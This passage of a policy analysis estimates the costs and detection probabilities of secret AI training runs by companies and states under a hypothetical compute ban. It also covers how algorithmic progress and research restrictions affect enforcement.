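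The estimate starts with the legal budget of $1.2 billion. Chips at twice the legal price and a dispersal factor of 1.2 raise it to about $2.5 billion. If half of the engineers in a discovered project go to prison for five years, each engineer faces a 38% chance of a sentence that costs them about $8.7 million. To accept that risk, 200 engineers would want about $660 million in extra pay. This adds 26% to the $2.5 billion, and guards and other precautions bring the combined factor for pay and security to 1.3.

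The project also risks losing its chips. After two years of a five-year life, they would keep 60% of their purchase price of about $2.2 billion. A 76% chance of losing $1.3 billion costs about $1 billion, or 0.8 times the legal budget. The full calculation is

1.75 × 1.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 = 3.5

The run would cost a shell company with nothing else to lose about $4.3 billion, more than the $3 billion that the company in the earlier example hoped to earn. For an established company worth $50 billion, a 76% chance of dissolution would add $38 billion to the expected cost.

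### Estimates for all nine cases

| Violator and size of run | Cost multiplier | Chance of detection | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company hiding from its government** | | | |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 / 2.3 / 9 | 3% / 8% / 58% | 1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 / 3.5 / 21 | 35% / 76% / 99% | 2 |
| 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.9 / 6 / 26 | 98% / over 99% / over 99% | 3 |
| **Company sheltered by its government** | | | |
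| 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 / 1.6 / 2.8 | 1% / 3% / 8% | 1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 / 1.7 / 3.0 | 11% / 28% / 73% | 2 |
| 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.1 / 1.9 / 3.2 | 46% / 89% / over 99% | 3 |
| **State program** | | | |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 / 1.1 / 2.7 | under 1% / 1% / 3% | 1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 / 1.1 / 2.9 | 5% / 13% / 42% | 2 |
| 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.0 / 1.2 / 3.1 | 19% / 46% / 89% | 3 |

The low and high values each combine inputs that all push the estimate in the same direction, so the true figure is unlikely to be near either end. The cost multipliers for 10^24 FLOP are rougher than the rest because staff would probably cost more than chips in such a small project. The multipliers for the sheltered company and the state program leave out sanctions and military attacks, which could cost far more than the project.

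A company hiding a frontier run would need about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than the estimated total smuggled to China through 2025. It would fail to gather that many chips, so the chance of detection hardly matters.

The estimates for states fit the nuclear record reasonably well. Their middle values imply a yearly detection rate of about 7% at 10^26 FLOP and 18% at the frontier, compared with 8–25% for nuclear programs. The rate is lower for the smaller run because its equipment closely resembles that of a lawful data center. At 18% a year, a hidden project would have an 87% chance of being discovered within ten years, which agrees with the AI Futures Project's view that discovery is very likely.

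*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 would cost roughly $441 million under the MIRI draft. That is below the middle estimates here for a company that hides its training. A legal 100-day run of that size would cost about $460 million by the method used here. The similarity between the two figures fits the low estimates for a company, which assume that chips cost no more than they do now.

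Chances of detection also have to be compared with what a violator stands to gain. Without the cost of the run, the earlier condition for offending becomes the one that Parshall uses:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A company with a 76% chance of being detected would need a gain more than three times the penalty to justify a violation. A state with a 13% chance would need a gain of only 15% of the penalty. If its leaders believed that a secret model would decide a conflict, very few penalties would deter them.

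Some companies could still profit. With the low values, a company that already owned its chips would spend about $1.5 billion on a 10^26 FLOP run and have a 65% chance of finishing undetected. If success were worth $3 billion, the company would make an average profit of about $400 million.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the worked example with one input changed at a time. The baseline is a 76% chance of detection and a cost multiplier of 3.5.

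| Input | Values tried | Chance of detection | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price ÷ legal price | 1 to 5 | No change | 2.0 to 8.3 |
| Dispersal factor | 1 to 2.4 | No change | 3.0 to 7.1 |
| Pay and security factor | 1.1 to 1.6 | No change | 3.1 to 4.2 |
| Years hidden | 1 to 3 | 51% to 88% | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Physical signs, yearly | 5% to 60% | 66% to 94% | 3.4 to 3.7 |
| Purchases, yearly | 10% to 50% | 65% to 89% | 3.4 to 3.7 |
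| Leaks per insider, yearly | 0.03% to 0.3% | 68% to 89% | 3.5 to 3.7 |

The choice of violator affects the chance of detection more than any other single input, though the size of the run matters about as much. The same run has a 76% chance of being detected if a hiding company carries it out, 28% if a sheltered company does, and 13% if a state program does. For a given violator and size, how long the run must stay hidden matters most. A state that already had the chips and buildings for a frontier run might need to hide it for only one year, which would cut the chance of detection from 46% to 18%.

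The cost of a secret run depends mainly on the price of chips, and therefore on whether the violator owned them before the ban. Extra pay for risking prison matters less. Longer prison sentences would raise the cost much less than an accurate count of existing chips would.

A longer training run needs fewer chips. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts could perform 10^27 FLOP in two years. In the same time, a single site with about 2,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run while drawing 3.3 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably spot. The site would still be hard to hide from a government that inspects its own territory. Fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power to hide that much demand, so 329 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding it within two years.

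### How better algorithms shrink the hidden site

Better algorithms now cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three a year, according to growth figures Parshall cites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes that algorithmic efficiency would grow by 50% a year under a strict ban. The table shows how long it would take at each rate for the computation needed to reach today's frontier capability to fall from 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

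| Training needed for today's frontier capability | Gain of 3× a year | Gain of 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 years | 8 years |
| 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP (100 days at a 10 MW site) | 4 years | 11 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 years | 14 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 years | 20 years |

At the current pace, a company that wanted to secretly reproduce today's best model would move from the frontier row of the estimates to the 10^26 row in about three years, and its chance of being caught would fall from over 99% to 76%. After about seven years it would reach the 10^24 row, where the chance is 8%. At the slower pace, reaching those rows would take about 8 and 20 years. Nobody knows whether either pace would continue that long, and some improvements work only in large runs.

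A violator could train an existing model further rather than start from scratch, which usually requires much less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for this later training. Only 29 H100s could reach that limit in 100 days.

As clandestine sites shrink, they also resemble more lawful data centers. The same analysis cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Governments could lower the legal threshold each year to keep covering the same capability, but then they would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

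### Whether a ban would slow algorithms

A ban would reduce the computing power available for experiments, make research harder to fund and drive some researchers out of the field. If criminalization cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its present level, and the square-root rule also held for total effort, progress would fall to between 10% and 32% of its present speed. Algorithms would then improve by about 12% to 42% a year, somewhat more slowly than the 50% assumed above. Both the size of the cut and the extension of the square-root rule to total effort are speculative.

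Enforcing restrictions on research would require other measures besides finding secret laboratories. Scher lists 28 promising ways to check compliance, including monitoring high-risk organizations and verifying how declared chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have not yet quantified how much a research ban would slow the decline in the amount of computation needed for dangerous AI.

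Advocates of a slowdown disagree about what to restrict. One commenter on *AI 2040* wanted strict limits on sharing AI research, like those the United States applies to military radar and nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another commenter asked what would keep an agreement between two governments stable if both held the same secret algorithm and each could run it without the other's knowledge. A third thought that heavy limits on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving.

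Slowing progress also has a drawback for enforcers, because it makes long, small runs worthwhile. When methods improve quickly, a developer who starts later can overtake one who has been training for a year. Parshall uses a standard formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + algorithm growth + spending growth)

The growth rates are continuous, so a factor of three a year counts as 1.1. At today's rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a strict ban, if hardware improves 6% a year, algorithms improve 50% and spending grows 3%, the limit is about two years. A violator could then do the same computation with a fifth of the chips by running them five times as long.

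A ban that slowed research would still gain more time than this loses. Cutting the chips by a factor of five is a one-time saving, equal to about a year and a half of progress at the current pace, while slower research helps every year it lasts. But slower research only delays the point at which hidden sites become too small to find. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, an agreement between governments that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. It predicts that this will take a few decades at most, and suggests that stopping it entirely might require authoritarian measures.

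Physical signs would stop being useful first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip to keep working even if developers split their training among fairly small clusters. But in the estimates for a small run, the company hiding it has only 20 insiders and buys fewer than 300 chips, so those two channels together would have about a 5% chance of exposing it within a year.
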